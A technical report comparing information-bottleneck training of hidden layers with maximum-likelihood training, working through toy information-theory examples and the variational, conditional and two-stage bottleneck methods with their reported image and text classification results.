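# Information-bottleneck training of every layer in a deep network, compared with maximum likelihood

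## Background: the two objectives and the quantities they use

A feed-forward neural network is a stack of layers that predicts the label of an input, such as an image. Each layer transforms a list of numbers from the layer before it and passes the result on. Maximum-likelihood training, the usual method, adjusts the numbers inside the layers (the weights) until the final output gives high probability to the correct labels. Information-bottleneck training adds the goal that each layer in between should keep what helps to predict the label and discard the rest of the input. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) posed the underlying compression problem for signals in general, and *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tishby and Zaslavsky, 2015) applied it to the hidden layers of a network.

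### The network as a chain

Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the correct label, $Z_1,\dots,Z_L$ the outputs of the hidden layers and $\hat Y$ the network's prediction. Together they form a Markov chain:

$$Y \to X \to Z_1 \to \dots \to Z_L \to \hat Y$$

In the Markov chain $Y \to X \to Z_1 \to Z_2 \to \cdots$, each variable depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. The arrow from the label $Y$ to the input $X$ means only that the network has no access to $Y$ except through $X$; the network still predicts $Y$ from $X$. A connection that skipped a layer, such as one from $Z_1$ straight to $Z_3$, would break the chain. Nguyen and Choi (2019), in *Markov Information Bottleneck to Improve Information Flow in Stochastic Neural Networks*, assume that there are no such connections and no feedback.

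Each layer defines a conditional distribution $p(z_l \mid z_{l-1})$. A deterministic layer puts all the probability on one value, so the same input always gives the same output. A stochastic layer samples its output from a distribution that depends on the previous layer's output. For example, suppose a neuron's weighted input is 2.2, which the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns into 0.90. A deterministic neuron outputs 0.90 every time, while a neuron in the binary stochastic networks that Nguyen and Choi train outputs 1 on about 90% of passes and 0 on the others. *Compressing Neural Networks using the Variational Information Bottleneck* (Dai, Zhu and Wipf, 2018) lists more familiar cases of stochastic layers, including dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, and variational autoencoders.

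### Measuring information

All the definitions use the same toy problem. The label $Y$ is a fair coin. The input $X$ consists of two bits, $A$ and $B$. $A$ agrees with $Y$ 90% of the time, and $B$ is another fair coin, independent of $Y$. Logarithms are base 2, so the units are bits.

Entropy, $H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$, measures how uncertain a variable is. Here $H(Y)$ is 1 bit and $H(X)$ is 2 bits. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty about the label given the input. In this example it is 0.469 bits, the same as the entropy of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time.

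The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a distribution $q$ is from a distribution $p$:

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$ is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions $p$ and $q$ are equal. For $p = (0.9, 0.1)$ and $q = (0.5, 0.5)$ it is 0.531 bits. Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives 0.737 bits, so the divergence is not symmetric and is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

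Mutual information, $I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$, is the drop in uncertainty about one variable that comes from knowing another. In the toy problem it is $1 - 0.469 = 0.531$ bits. This matches the divergence above because $I(X;Y)$ equals the average divergence of $p(y \mid x)$ from $p(y)$. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, note that mutual information is zero exactly when the variables are independent, and that no invertible recoding changes it. Because of the second property, a layer could scramble its input with any invertible code and keep its 0.531 bits about the label, however hard the code made it for the next layer to extract the label.

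A statistic $T$ computed from $X$ is sufficient for $Y$ if nothing else in $X$ helps predict $Y$ once $T$ is known, or equivalently if $I(T;Y) = I(X;Y)$. The whole input is trivially sufficient. $A$ alone is also sufficient, since it keeps all 0.531 bits of information about $Y$, and it carries only 1 of the input's 2 bits. $A is the minimal sufficient statistic, meaning that one can compute it from any other sufficient statistic.

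The last tool is the data-processing inequality: if $Y \to X \to Z$, then $I(Z;Y) \le I(X;Y)$. Processing can lose information about the label but cannot create it. Suppose that a layer copies $A$ but flips the copy 10% of the time. The copy now agrees with $Y$ only 82% of the time, and the information about the label falls from 0.531 bits to 0.320. No later layer can recover the missing 0.211. Applied down the whole network, the inequality gives two descending sequences:

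$$I(X;Y) \ge I(Z_1;Y) \ge \dots \ge I(Z_L;Y), \qquad H(X) \ge I(Z_1;X) \ge \dots \ge I(Z_L;X)$$

Every network of this kind therefore loses information with depth, or at best holds it level. Which information it loses depends on training.

### Maximum likelihood

Given $N$ training pairs $(x_n, y_n)$, maximum likelihood minimises the average negative log-probability that the network gives to the correct label:

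$$\mathcal{L}_{ML} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(\hat Y = y_n \mid x_n)$$

For a classifier, maximizing likelihood means minimizing the cross-entropy loss. The final layer outputs a probability $p_k$ for each class $k$, and the label is encoded as a "one-hot" vector $q$ with a 1 at the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The cross-entropy, $-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$, therefore equals the negative log-probability of the correct class. Lecture notes from the University of Cambridge likewise describe training with softmax cross-entropy and one-hot coding as a maximum-likelihood fit to categorical data.

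With unlimited data the loss splits into two parts:

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log p(\hat Y = Y \mid X)] = H(Y \mid X) + \mathbb{E}_X\, D_{KL}\big(p(y \mid x) \,\|\, p(\hat y \mid x)\big)$$

The first part depends only on the problem, so no network can reduce it. The second measures how far the network's predictions are from the true probabilities. In the toy problem, a network that always predicts 50–50 has a loss of 1 bit. One that follows $A$ with 90% confidence has the minimum loss, 0.469 bits, and an overconfident one that follows $A$ with 99% confidence has a loss of 0.677 bits.

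The hidden layers appear nowhere in this. They do enter the calculation of $p(\hat y \mid x)$, which for a stochastic network is

$$p(\hat y \mid x) = \int \prod_{l=1}^{L+1} p(z_l \mid z_{l-1})\, dz_1 \cdots dz_L, \qquad z_0 = x,\; z_{L+1} = \hat y$$

but the integral averages them out before the loss looks at the result. Consider two networks for the toy problem. One drops $B$ at the first layer. The other carries $B$ all the way to the last hidden layer and ignores it only there. Both make the same predictions, so both have a loss of 0.469 bits, and maximum likelihood gives no reason to prefer either. This is Nguyen and Choi's complaint about it: the principle treats the network as a whole and takes no explicit account of what each hidden layer contributes. The complaint is fair as a description of the objective. It does not follow that maximum likelihood leaves the hidden layers badly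 organised, since training adjusts their weights too, through their effect on the output.

### The information-bottleneck problem

Tishby and colleagues started from rate-distortion theory, the standard account of lossy compression. It gives the fewest bits needed to describe a signal while keeping the reconstruction within an allowed distortion, but the user must choose how to measure distortion, and for speech nobody knows the right measure. Tishby and colleagues added a second variable that determines which features of the signal matter. For speech, this variable can be the transcript, which has an entropy orders of magnitude lower than the sound wave.

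So take the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ as known, and look for a possibly random mapping $p(z \mid x)$ from the input to a representation $Z$ that solves

$$\min_{p(z \mid x)} I(Z;X) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(Z;Y) \ge \alpha$$

The quantity $I(Z;Y)$ is the relevance of $Z$. The quantity $I(Z;X)$ is the compression term, and a lower value means a more compressed representation. A Lagrange multiplier $\beta$ turns the constraint into a price, which gives the information-bottleneck Lagrangian:

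$$\mathcal{L}_{IB} = -I(Z;Y) + \beta\, I(Z;X)$$

At $\beta = 0$ there is no penalty on $I(Z;X)$, so $Z = X$ is optimal. At $\beta \ge 1$ a constant $Z$ is optimal, because the data-processing inequality gives $I(Z;Y) \le I(Z;X)$ and the penalty $\beta I(Z;X)$ is therefore at least as large as $I(Z;Y)$. The interesting values of $\beta$ lie between 0 and 1.

Tishby and colleagues showed that the optimal mapping satisfies

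$$p(z \mid x) = \frac{p(z)}{N(x,\beta)} \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, D_{KL}\big[p(y \mid x) \,\|\, p(y \mid z)\big]\Big)$$

where $N(x,\beta)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Each input goes mostly to those values of $z$ whose label distribution resembles its own. In the toy problem the inputs $(A,B) = (1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ have the same label distribution, so the formula treats them identically and $B$ drops out without anyone having marked it as irrelevant. The formula is not yet an answer, since $p(z)$ and $p(y \mid z)$ on the right depend on the mapping on the left. Tishby and colleagues solve it by cycling through the three distributions, updating each in turn, in the manner of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm from rate-distortion theory. The cycle converges, though not necessarily to the best solution.

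For two correlated fair coins Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai (2020), in *On the Information Bottleneck Problems*, give the optimum in closed form. The best $Z$ is a copy of $A$ that flips with some probability $q$. Writing $h(q)$ for the entropy of a coin with bias $q$, the compression term is $1 - h(q)$ and the relevance is $1 - h(0.1(1-q) + 0.9q)$. Some values:

| Flip probability $q$ | Compression term $I(Z;X)$ | Relevance $I(Z;Y)$ | $\beta$ at which this $Z$ is optimal |
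|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.531 | 0 (limit) |
| 0.01 | 0.919 | 0.506 | 0.37 |
| 0.10 | 0.531 | 0.320 | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.189 | 0.119 | 0.62 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 and above |

Plotting the third column against the second gives the optimal trade-off curve, often called the information curve. No representation of $X$ can lie above it. The plane it is drawn in, with information about the input on the horizontal axis and information about the label on the vertical axis, is called the information plane. The curve's slope at any point equals $\beta$, and it flattens to the right. The first 0.189 bits about the input add 0.119 bits about the label, while the last 0.081 bits add only 0.025.

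The table also shows why so much work on this objective uses stochastic layers. At $\beta = 0.55$, an exact copy of $A$ gives $\mathcal{L}_{IB} = +0.019$ and a constant gives 0. The copy with 10% noise gives −0.028, better than both. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy mention correlated coins as a case where a random mapping does strictly better than any deterministic one. They describe the bottleneck as a relaxed version of the minimal sufficient statistic, in which the mapping can be random and can keep only part of the relevant information.

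### Where β stands

In this report, $\beta$ multiplies the compression term, so a larger $\beta$ means more compression. Conventions vary, and "increasing $\beta$" can mean opposite things in two papers with nearly identical formulas. Tishby and colleagues, and Tishby and Zaslavsky, minimise $I(Z;X) - \beta I(Z;Y)$, which puts the weight on relevance. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, put it on compression and note the difference in a footnote. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy use both conventions in one tutorial, and Nguyen and Choi put $\beta$ on relevance in their theory but on compression in their training objective. Dividing the relevance-weighted objective by $\beta$ gives the compression-weighted one with weight $1/\beta$, so a weight of $10^{-3}$ on compression is equivalent to a weight of 1,000 on relevance.

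### A bottleneck at every layer

The 1999 problem has a single representation. Tishby and Zaslavsky observed that a deep network has a whole chain of them, and that the data-processing inequality makes each one a possible point of irreversible loss. The output can retain all the relevant information only if every layer is a sufficient statistic of its input. Asking in addition for the most concise representation at each step, they concluded that each layer should raise $I(Z_l;Y)$ as far as possible while lowering $I(Z_{l-1};Z_l)$, its information about the layer before. As something to minimise, this is

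$$\mathcal{L}_l = -I(Z_l;Y) + \beta_l\, I(Z_{l-1};Z_l)$$

and most of the per-layer training methods descend from it.

The compression term here measures a layer's information about the previous layer, whereas the 1999 problem used information about the input. By the data-processing inequality, $I(Z_l;X) \le I(Z_{l-1};Z_l)$, so reducing $I(Z_{l-1};Z_l)$ also limits $I(Z_l;X)$, but the two can differ a good deal. Let $Z_1$ be the copy of $A$ with 10% noise and let $Z_2$ repeat $Z_1$ exactly. Then $Z_2$ holds 0.531 bits about the input but a full bit about $Z_1$. The extra 0.469 bits come from noise that the first layer added, and the second layer's compression term penalizes them along with the information about the input.

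Tishby and Zaslavsky also wrote the criterion in a second form, which charges each layer for the relevant information it loses, $I(Z_{l-1};Y \mid Z_l) = I(Z_{l-1};Y) - I(Z_l;Y)$. For one layer, with everything before it held constant, the two forms have the same minimum. They part company when someone adds them up over a network and trains all the layers together. With a common $\beta$ the losses telescope:

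$$\sum_{l=1}^{L+1}\Big[ I(Z_{l-1};Y \mid Z_l) + \beta\, I(Z_{l-1};Z_l)\Big] = I(X;Y) - I(\hat Y;Y) + \beta \sum_{l=1}^{L+1} I(Z_{l-1};Z_l)$$

The relevance terms for the hidden layers cancel and only the output's relevance remains, much as in maximum likelihood. An objective that rewards the hidden layers for relevance must contain $-I(Z_l;Y)$ for each of them.

Tishby and Zaslavsky's reason for compressing, even if maximum likelihood already predicts well, was to improve generalisation from limited data. They relied on a bound by Shamir, Sabato and Tishby: with $n$ training examples, the true relevance of a representation can fall short of its measured relevance by an amount of order $K|\mathcal{Y}|/\sqrt{n}$, where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of classes and $K$ is the number of values the representation takes, effectively about $2^{I(Z;X)}$. A representation that keeps fewer bits about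 the input has a smaller $K$ and therefore a tighter bound. This worst-case bound is very loose, however. With ten classes, 60,000 examples and the unstated constant taken as 1, the bound allows a 10-bit representation a shortfall of about 42 bits, although the relevance cannot exceed 3.3 bits. The possible shortfall drops below one bit only for representations of less than about 4.6 bits. The bound is a reason to try compression, but experiments are needed to show whether compression improves accuracy.

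Tishby and Zaslavsky reported no experiments. They drew a hypothetical path of a network's layers across the information plane and called for new training algorithms to move the layers closer to the optimal curve. They expected this to require random mappings between layers. The sigmoid layers in their account were deterministic, however, and for such layers $I(Z_l;X)$ is infinite or constant for almost all weights. Alemi and colleagues attribute the lack of results to reliance on the Blahut–Arimoto cycle, which is infeasible for deep networks. It needs the joint distribution of inputs and labels, which nobody can write down for images. Their method replaces the intractable distributions with chosen ones and trains on the resulting bounds.

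## One bottleneck layer: the deep variational information bottleneck

The variational information bottleneck (VIB) of Alemi and colleagues applies the information-bottleneck objective to a single hidden layer $Z$. The layers up to $Z$ form an encoder, which turns an input $x$ into a distribution $p(z \mid x)$ and samples $z$ from it. The layers after $Z$ form a decoder, which predicts the label from the sample. The encoder and the data together fix every other distribution in the problem, including two that the objective needs:

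$$p(z) = \int p(z \mid x)\,p(x)\,dx, \qquad p(y \mid z) = \frac{1}{p(z)}\int p(y \mid x)\,p(z \mid x)\,p(x)\,dx$$

Both integrals run over all possible inputs, so VIB replaces each with a chosen distribution. Because the Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, the error from each substitution has a known sign.

### The bound on relevance

Splitting the label's entropy off from the definition of relevance gives

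$$I(Z;Y) = \mathbb{E}_{p(y,z)} \log\frac{p(y \mid z)}{p(y)} = H(Y) + \mathbb{E}_{p(y,z)} \log p(y \mid z)$$

Here $p(y \mid z)$ is the relevance decoder, the best possible prediction of the label from $z$. Now let $q(y \mid z)$ be the prediction that the decoder network makes. For any fixed $z$,

$$\sum_y p(y \mid z)\log p(y \mid z) - \sum_y p(y \mid z)\log q(y \mid z) = D_{KL}\big(p(y \mid z)\,\|\,q(y \mid z)\big) \ge 0$$

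Averaging over $z$ and substituting:

$$I(Z;Y) = H(Y) + \mathbb{E}\log q(y \mid z) + \mathbb{E}_z D_{KL}\big(p(y \mid z)\,\|\,q(y \mid z)\big) \ge H(Y) + \mathbb{E}\log q(y \mid z)$$

The gap is the average divergence between the best predictions available from $z$ and the network's predictions, so a better decoder narrows it. *TIB* (2026) calls this inequality the Barber–Agakov bound. Since $Z$ depends on the label only through $X$, one can estimate the average on the right without integrating over inputs, by drawing a labelled example from the data, drawing $z$ from the encoder, and evaluating $\log q(y \mid z)$.

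In the toy problem, let $Z$ be the copy of $A$ with 10% noise, whose relevance is 0.320 bits. A decoder that gives the target a 90% probability of matching $Z$, instead of the correct 82%, gives a bound of 0.277 bits. The missing 0.043 bits are the divergence between the correct prediction and the decoder's.

### The bound on compression

The compression term contains the intractable marginal $p(z)$. Let $r(z)$ be a chosen substitute. Since $\log\frac{p(z \mid x)}{p(z)} = \log\frac{p(z \mid x)}{r(z)} - \log\frac{p(z)}{r(z)}$, averaging gives

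$$I(Z;X) = \mathbb{E}_x D_{KL}\big(p(z \mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\big) - D_{KL}\big(p(z)\,\|\,r(z)\big) \le \mathbb{E}_x D_{KL}\big(p(z \mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\big)$$

This time the gap is the divergence of $p(z)$, the distribution of codes over the whole dataset, from the chosen marginal $r(z)$.

Combining the bounds gives the VIB loss, and keeping the gaps gives its exact relation to the information-bottleneck Lagrangian:

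$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(y \mid z)] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x D_{KL}\big(p(z \mid x)\|r(z)\big) = \mathcal{L}_{IB} + H(Y) + \mathbb{E}_z D_{KL}\big(p(y \mid z)\|q(y \mid z)\big) + \beta D_{KL}\big(p(z)\|r(z)\big)$$

Tavakoli and Bose (2026) prove this decomposition in two lines in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*. $H(Y)$ is constant, but the two gaps depend on the encoder, so training can lower the loss by shrinking a gap without improving the trade-off between relevance and compression.

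A loose bound can reverse the ranking of two codes. In the toy problem at $\beta = 0.55$, the noisy copy of $A$ has $\mathcal{L}_{IB} = -0.028$, which beats a constant code at 0. The copy is 0 or 1 equally often. If $r(z)$ gives these values probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, the bound on the compression term rises from 0.531 to 0.657 bits. Even with a perfect decoder, the noisy copy then scores +0.041, so minimising the bound would favour a code that carries no information about the input.

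Alemi and colleagues fix $r(z)$ as a standard normal distribution, so only the encoder can close this gap, by bringing the distribution of its codes closer to $r(z)$. *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (2026) argues that the gap then acts as uncontrolled regularisation beyond the bottleneck objective, which makes it hard to attribute VIB's gains to compression.

Wieczorek and Roth (2020), in *On the Difference Between the Information Bottleneck and the Deep Information Bottleneck*, found a tension between the chain $Y - X - Z$, which the derivation assumes, and the decoder network, which treats the label as depending on the input only through the code, $X - Z - Y$. Requiring both chains rules out many joint distributions. They show that the relevance bound still holds without $Y - X - Z$, but with two more non-negative gap terms, one of them $I(Y;Z \mid X)$. The problem is milder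 for an ordinary classifier. The encoder never sees the label, so $Y - X - Z$ holds regardless of the decoder, and the decoder gap already includes any mismatch between $q(y \mid z)$ and the true $p(y \mid z)$.

### Training on the bounds

With $N$ training pairs, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{VIB} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^N \Big( \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x_n)}\big[-\log q(y_n \mid z)\big] + \beta\, D_{KL}\big(p(z \mid x_n)\,\|\,r(z)\big)\Big)$$

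Gradient descent cannot differentiate through a random draw. Alemi and colleagues use the reparameterisation trick, which moves the randomness outside the network. The encoder outputs a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for each unit of the bottleneck, the program draws $\epsilon$ from a standard normal, and the code is

$$z = \mu(x) + \sigma(x)\,\epsilon$$

With mean 1, standard deviation 0.5 and $\epsilon = 0.6$, the code $z$ is 1.3. For a fixed $\epsilon$, $z$ is a differentiable function of the mean and standard deviation. Raising the mean raises $z$ by the same amount, and raising the standard deviation raises $z$ by 0.6 times the increase. A single draw of $\epsilon$ per example gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient.

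The divergence of a Gaussian code from a standard normal has a closed form. For one unit, in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits),

$$D_{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\big) = \tfrac12\big(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln\sigma^2\big)$$

For mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, this is $\tfrac12(1 + 0.25 - 1 + 1.386) = 0.82$ nats, or 1.18 bits. Half a nat comes from the mean's distance from zero, and the rest from the narrow standard deviation. The KL divergence is zero only at mean 0 and standard deviation 1, where the code is pure noise. It grows without limit as the standard deviation shrinks toward zero, by nearly one bit per halving once the standard deviation is small. If the noise on each unit is independent, the total is the sum of the units' KL divergences.

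### Term by term against maximum likelihood

At $\beta = 0$ only the cross-entropy term remains. It resembles the maximum-likelihood loss, but the noise makes a difference. Take a bottleneck of one unit with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and a decoder that gives the correct label the probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$:

| Loss | Formula | Value in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic network, maximum likelihood | $-\log q(y \mid \mu(x))$ | 0.127 |
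| Stochastic network, maximum likelihood | $-\log \mathbb{E}_z[q(y \mid z)]$ | 0.169 |
| VIB at $\beta = 0$ | $\mathbb{E}_z[-\log q(y \mid z)]$ | 0.183 |

The log-likelihood of a stochastic network is the logarithm of the average predicted probability over samples of $z$, whereas VIB averages the logarithms of the predicted probabilities. By Jensen's inequality, VIB at $\beta = 0$ therefore minimises an upper bound on the stochastic network's maximum-likelihood loss. The practical advantage is that one sample of $z$ gives an unbiased estimate of this bound, but not of the maximum-likelihood loss itself.

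Alemi and colleagues also derive an approximation for the extra cost over the deterministic network. For a softmax decoder with weights $W$, code covariance $\Sigma$ and predicted probabilities $s$ at the mean, it is

$$\tfrac12 \operatorname{tr}\!\big(W\Sigma W^\top[\operatorname{diag}(s) - s s^\top]\big)$$

The bracketed term is close to zero when the decoder is nearly certain and large when it gives similar probabilities to different classes, so noise raises the loss substantially only for codes near a decision boundary. In the example, the approximation gives 0.052 nats, against an actual difference of 0.056. At $\beta = 0$, nothing stops the encoder from removing this increase by shrinking its noise, and Alemi and colleagues observed that the standard deviations fell towards zero and the network became nearly deterministic.

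The KL term penalizes precision, so the encoder keeps fine detail only where it improves the prediction enough to offset the penalty. In the example, cutting the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01 raises the KL by 4.1 nats, which adds 0.004 to the loss at $\beta = 10^{-3}$. The same cut lowers the cross-entropy by about 0.056, so the encoder makes it. If the decoder already classifies an input with near certainty, cutting the noise barely lowers the cross-entropy, so the noise stays.

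The relevance term, by contrast, adds almost nothing to maximum likelihood, because the cross-entropy equals $H(Y)$ minus the variational relevance, so lowering one raises the other. With one bottleneck, the new parts are the noise and the compression penalty. Alemi and colleagues named a bottleneck at every layer as future work, which requires bounds for a whole chain of codes.

### The 2016 experiments

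The first test used MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. The encoder had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and a 256-unit Gaussian bottleneck, and the decoder was a single softmax layer. Alemi and colleagues trained for 200 epochs with no other regularisation and compared the result with deterministic networks:

| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 1.38% |
| Dropout | 1.34% |
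| Confidence penalty | 1.36% (1.17% in the work that proposed it) |
| Label smoothing | 1.40% (1.23% in the same work) |
| VIB, $\beta = 10^{-3}$ | 1.13% |

The confidence penalty and label smoothing both discourage overconfident predictions. VIB made 25 fewer errors on 10,000 test images than plain maximum likelihood, but only four fewer than the best published figure for the confidence penalty. A difference of four errors is too small to rank VIB against the confidence penalty, and Alemi and colleagues did not claim that VIB was the best regulariser.

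Error rose sharply once $\beta$ passed about $10^{-2}$, where the code held less than the 3.3 bits needed to identify one of ten digits. With very small $\beta$, the noise vanished and the network overfitted. The best results came when the code held roughly 10 to 100 bits about each image, measured by the upper bound. Letting more information through kept raising relevance on the training set, but not always on the test set.

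For ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, Alemi and colleagues took the 1,536 features from the second-to-last layer of a pretrained network, Inception ResNet V2, and trained only the layers they added on top. These were two 1,024-unit layers, a 1,024-unit bottleneck and a softmax layer. VIB with $\beta = 0.01$ reached 80.12% accuracy with about 45 bits per image. At $\beta = 0$ the code held more than 10,000 bits and accuracy was 78.87%, while the deterministic version reached 78.75%. The KL term therefore raised accuracy by more than a percentage point over both. The original network, with its own final layer on the same features, had 80.4%, so the bottleneck mostly recovered accuracy that the added layers had lost. Alemi and colleagues attributed the shortfall to short training or poor settings.

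"Deep Variational Information Bottleneck" gives more emphasis to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to fool a classifier. On MNIST, an attack that searches for the smallest successful change reduced the deterministic and dropout networks to 0% accuracy, while VIB networks kept much of theirs over a broad range of $\beta$. On ImageNet, the attacker tried to get 30 correctly classified images labeled "soccer ball". This worked for all 30 against the deterministic networks and for 17 against VIB.

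Later tests undermined these robustness results. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021), which Alemi co-wrote, repeated the MNIST set-up. VIB again did better under a simple one-step attack, but some of its scores were implausibly high. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a change of 0.5 per pixel can turn every image solid grey, so no classifier should then exceed 10% accuracy. VIB did, which meant that the attack was missing inputs that would have fooled it. A 40-step attack, restarted from many random points, reduced accuracy at $\beta = 0.01$ to zero. Korshunova and colleagues concluded that VIB distorts the gradients that attackers follow, and that earlier work had overestimated its robustness. The 2016 ImageNet attack also followed gradients, so the same doubt applies to it.

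They also built a problem with one feature that determines the label and another that agrees with the label 90% of the time. An ideal bottleneck could keep only one bit, the sign of the reliable feature. The trained VIB classifier used both features, and an attacker could fool it by changing the weaker one.

### VIB as half of a Bayesian method

Alemi, Morningstar and colleagues (2020), in *VIB is Half Bayes*, derived the same loss without mentioning mutual information. Their starting point is that a training set usually contains one label per input, drawn from $p(y \mid x)$. Maximum likelihood treats that draw as the whole truth and can settle on a deterministic code that fits it. A PAC-Bayes bound, a type of guarantee that holds with high probability over the random draw of the data, limits the damage. With probability at least $1 - \xi$,

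$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(y \mid z)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[-\log q(y_{\text{obs}} \mid z)\big] + \beta\, D_{KL}\big(p(z \mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\big)\Big] + C$$

where $y_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed label and $C$ does not depend on the encoder. The outer average still runs over all inputs in the world. Replacing it with the training inputs, as maximum likelihood does, gives the VIB loss. VIB therefore guards against an unlucky draw of labels and does nothing about an unlucky draw of inputs, and like maximum likelihood it gives no bound on the error on new data.

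The demonstration used ten noisy points from a cubic curve. At those ten inputs, the maximum-likelihood network's predictions diverged from the true distribution by an average of 1,090 bits, because the network had become almost certain of them. The average divergence was 0.76 bits for VIB at its best setting and 0.33 bits for a fully Bayesian network. Sampling for the Bayesian network took eight times as long as maximum-likelihood training, while VIB took no noticeable extra time. VIB was less dependable over the whole range of inputs, where its average divergence was 1.08 bits at one value of $\beta$ and 1,130 bits at another.

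This reading requires a fixed decoder and a fixed $r(z)$, because $C$ depends on both. Standard VIB learns its decoder, so the guarantee does not directly apply to it. Alemi, Morningstar and colleagues met the condition on MNIST by using a decoder without parameters, and reached 99.4% accuracy against 99.2% for the deterministic network. Few MNIST images have a doubtful label, so guarding against label noise can help only a little there. Adding a second penalty, on the distribution of the encoder's weights, covers the inputs as well and makes the method fully Bayesian. *Fully Bayesian VIB-DeepSSM* (2023) uses that version to represent uncertainty in the model's weights.

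### Tightening the bounds

VIB's normal marginal charges the encoder for everything in the code, including the identity of the class. Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, avoid this with the conditional entropy bottleneck. Because $Z$ depends on the label only through $X$, the compression term splits into $I(Z;X) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;X \mid Y)$, and the Lagrangian becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{IB} = (1-\beta)\Big[-I(Z;Y) + \tfrac{\beta}{1-\beta}\, I(Z;X \mid Y)\Big]$$

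The objective now penalises only the residual information, $I(Z;X \mid Y)$. In the toy problem, an exact copy of $A$ holds 1 bit about the input, of which 0.531 bits are about the label and 0.469 are residual. To bound the residual part, Fischer and Alemi replace $r(z)$ with a learned distribution $r(z \mid y)$ for each class. The bound exceeds the residual information by the average divergence of $p(z \mid y)$ from $r(z \mid y)$, and training can shrink this gap by moving the class distributions towards the codes. With unit noise, the penalty on an input is half the squared distance between its mean code and the centre of its class. *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck* (2026) uses the same type of bound for networks that communicate in pulses.

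Fischer and Alemi trained 25 such networks with different penalties on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Those with $\beta$ above about 0.27 collapsed to guessing. The others reached between 93.9% and 95.1% accuracy, compared with 94.4% for the deterministic baseline. All of these networks lacked batch normalisation, a standard rescaling of each layer's outputs, because it hurt robustness. A deterministic network with it reached 97.3%, so batch normalisation affected plain accuracy far more than the bottleneck did. Fischer and Alemi reported larger gains in robustness than in accuracy, but Korshunova and colleagues also tested conditional bottlenecks on CIFAR-10 and called the evidence inconclusive. Under their strongest attacks, the best bottleneck network kept 15.8% accuracy and the deterministic networks 0%, with wide variation between random seeds.

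Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues (2024), in *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning*, changed the relevance bound instead. VIB drops the constant $H(Y)$ from its loss. They put back the smaller of $H(Y)$ and the entropy of the decoder's own prediction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{VUB} = \mathcal{L}_{VIB} - \min\{H(Y),\, H(q(y \mid z))\}$$

This bound is tighter than the VIB loss with $H(Y)$ left out, but not tighter than the original inequality with $H(Y)$ kept, since the minimum can never exceed $H(Y)$. Because $H(Y)$ is constant, including it has no effect on training. The new reward for uncertain predictions does affect training, and it works much like the confidence penalty from the 2016 comparison. The accuracy gains over VIB are therefore weak evidence that a tighter bound helps.

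The new loss clearly improved on VIB. On ImageNet features, the best VIB model scored 73.7% and the best model with the new loss scored 75.5%, but the original network scored 77.2%. On IMDB film reviews, with features from the language model BERT, VIB scored 91.0%, the new loss 93.2% and the original model 93.0%. Weingarten and colleagues give a standard deviation of half a point for the 93.2%, so the new loss only matches the original model's accuracy on IMDB.

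### Maximum likelihood first, compression afterwards

VIB trains a new encoder for every value of $\beta$. Tavakoli and Bose asked how much of the encoder has to know $\beta$ at all. Their answer turns on the sufficiency deficit of a representation $F(X)$, the label information it loses:

$$\epsilon_F = I(X;Y) - I(F(X);Y)$$

If the deficit is zero, one can freeze $F$ and add a small noisy compressor after it with no loss at any $\beta$. In the toy problem, this holds when $F$ keeps only $A$, because any code built from both bits can be replaced by one whose distribution is averaged over $B$. The averaged code needs only $A$, has the same relationship to the label, and holds no more information about the input than the original code. When the deficit is positive and the input takes finitely many values, the worst loss over all $\beta$ is at least $\epsilon_F$ and at most a function that shrinks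 roughly like $\sqrt{\epsilon_F}\,\log(1/\epsilon_F)$.

Cross-entropy training lowers an upper bound on the deficit, so maximum likelihood alone can do the first stage. Tavakoli and Bose used cross-entropy to train a small convolutional network on each of four image datasets, with 5,000 images each. They then froze the network and fitted a compressor and decoder to its ten output probabilities for each of eight values of $\beta$ between 0.005 and 0.5. This two-stage method averaged 65.6% accuracy, compared with 57.3% for VIB networks trained end to end. It used an estimated 7.7 times less computation and took about half the training time.

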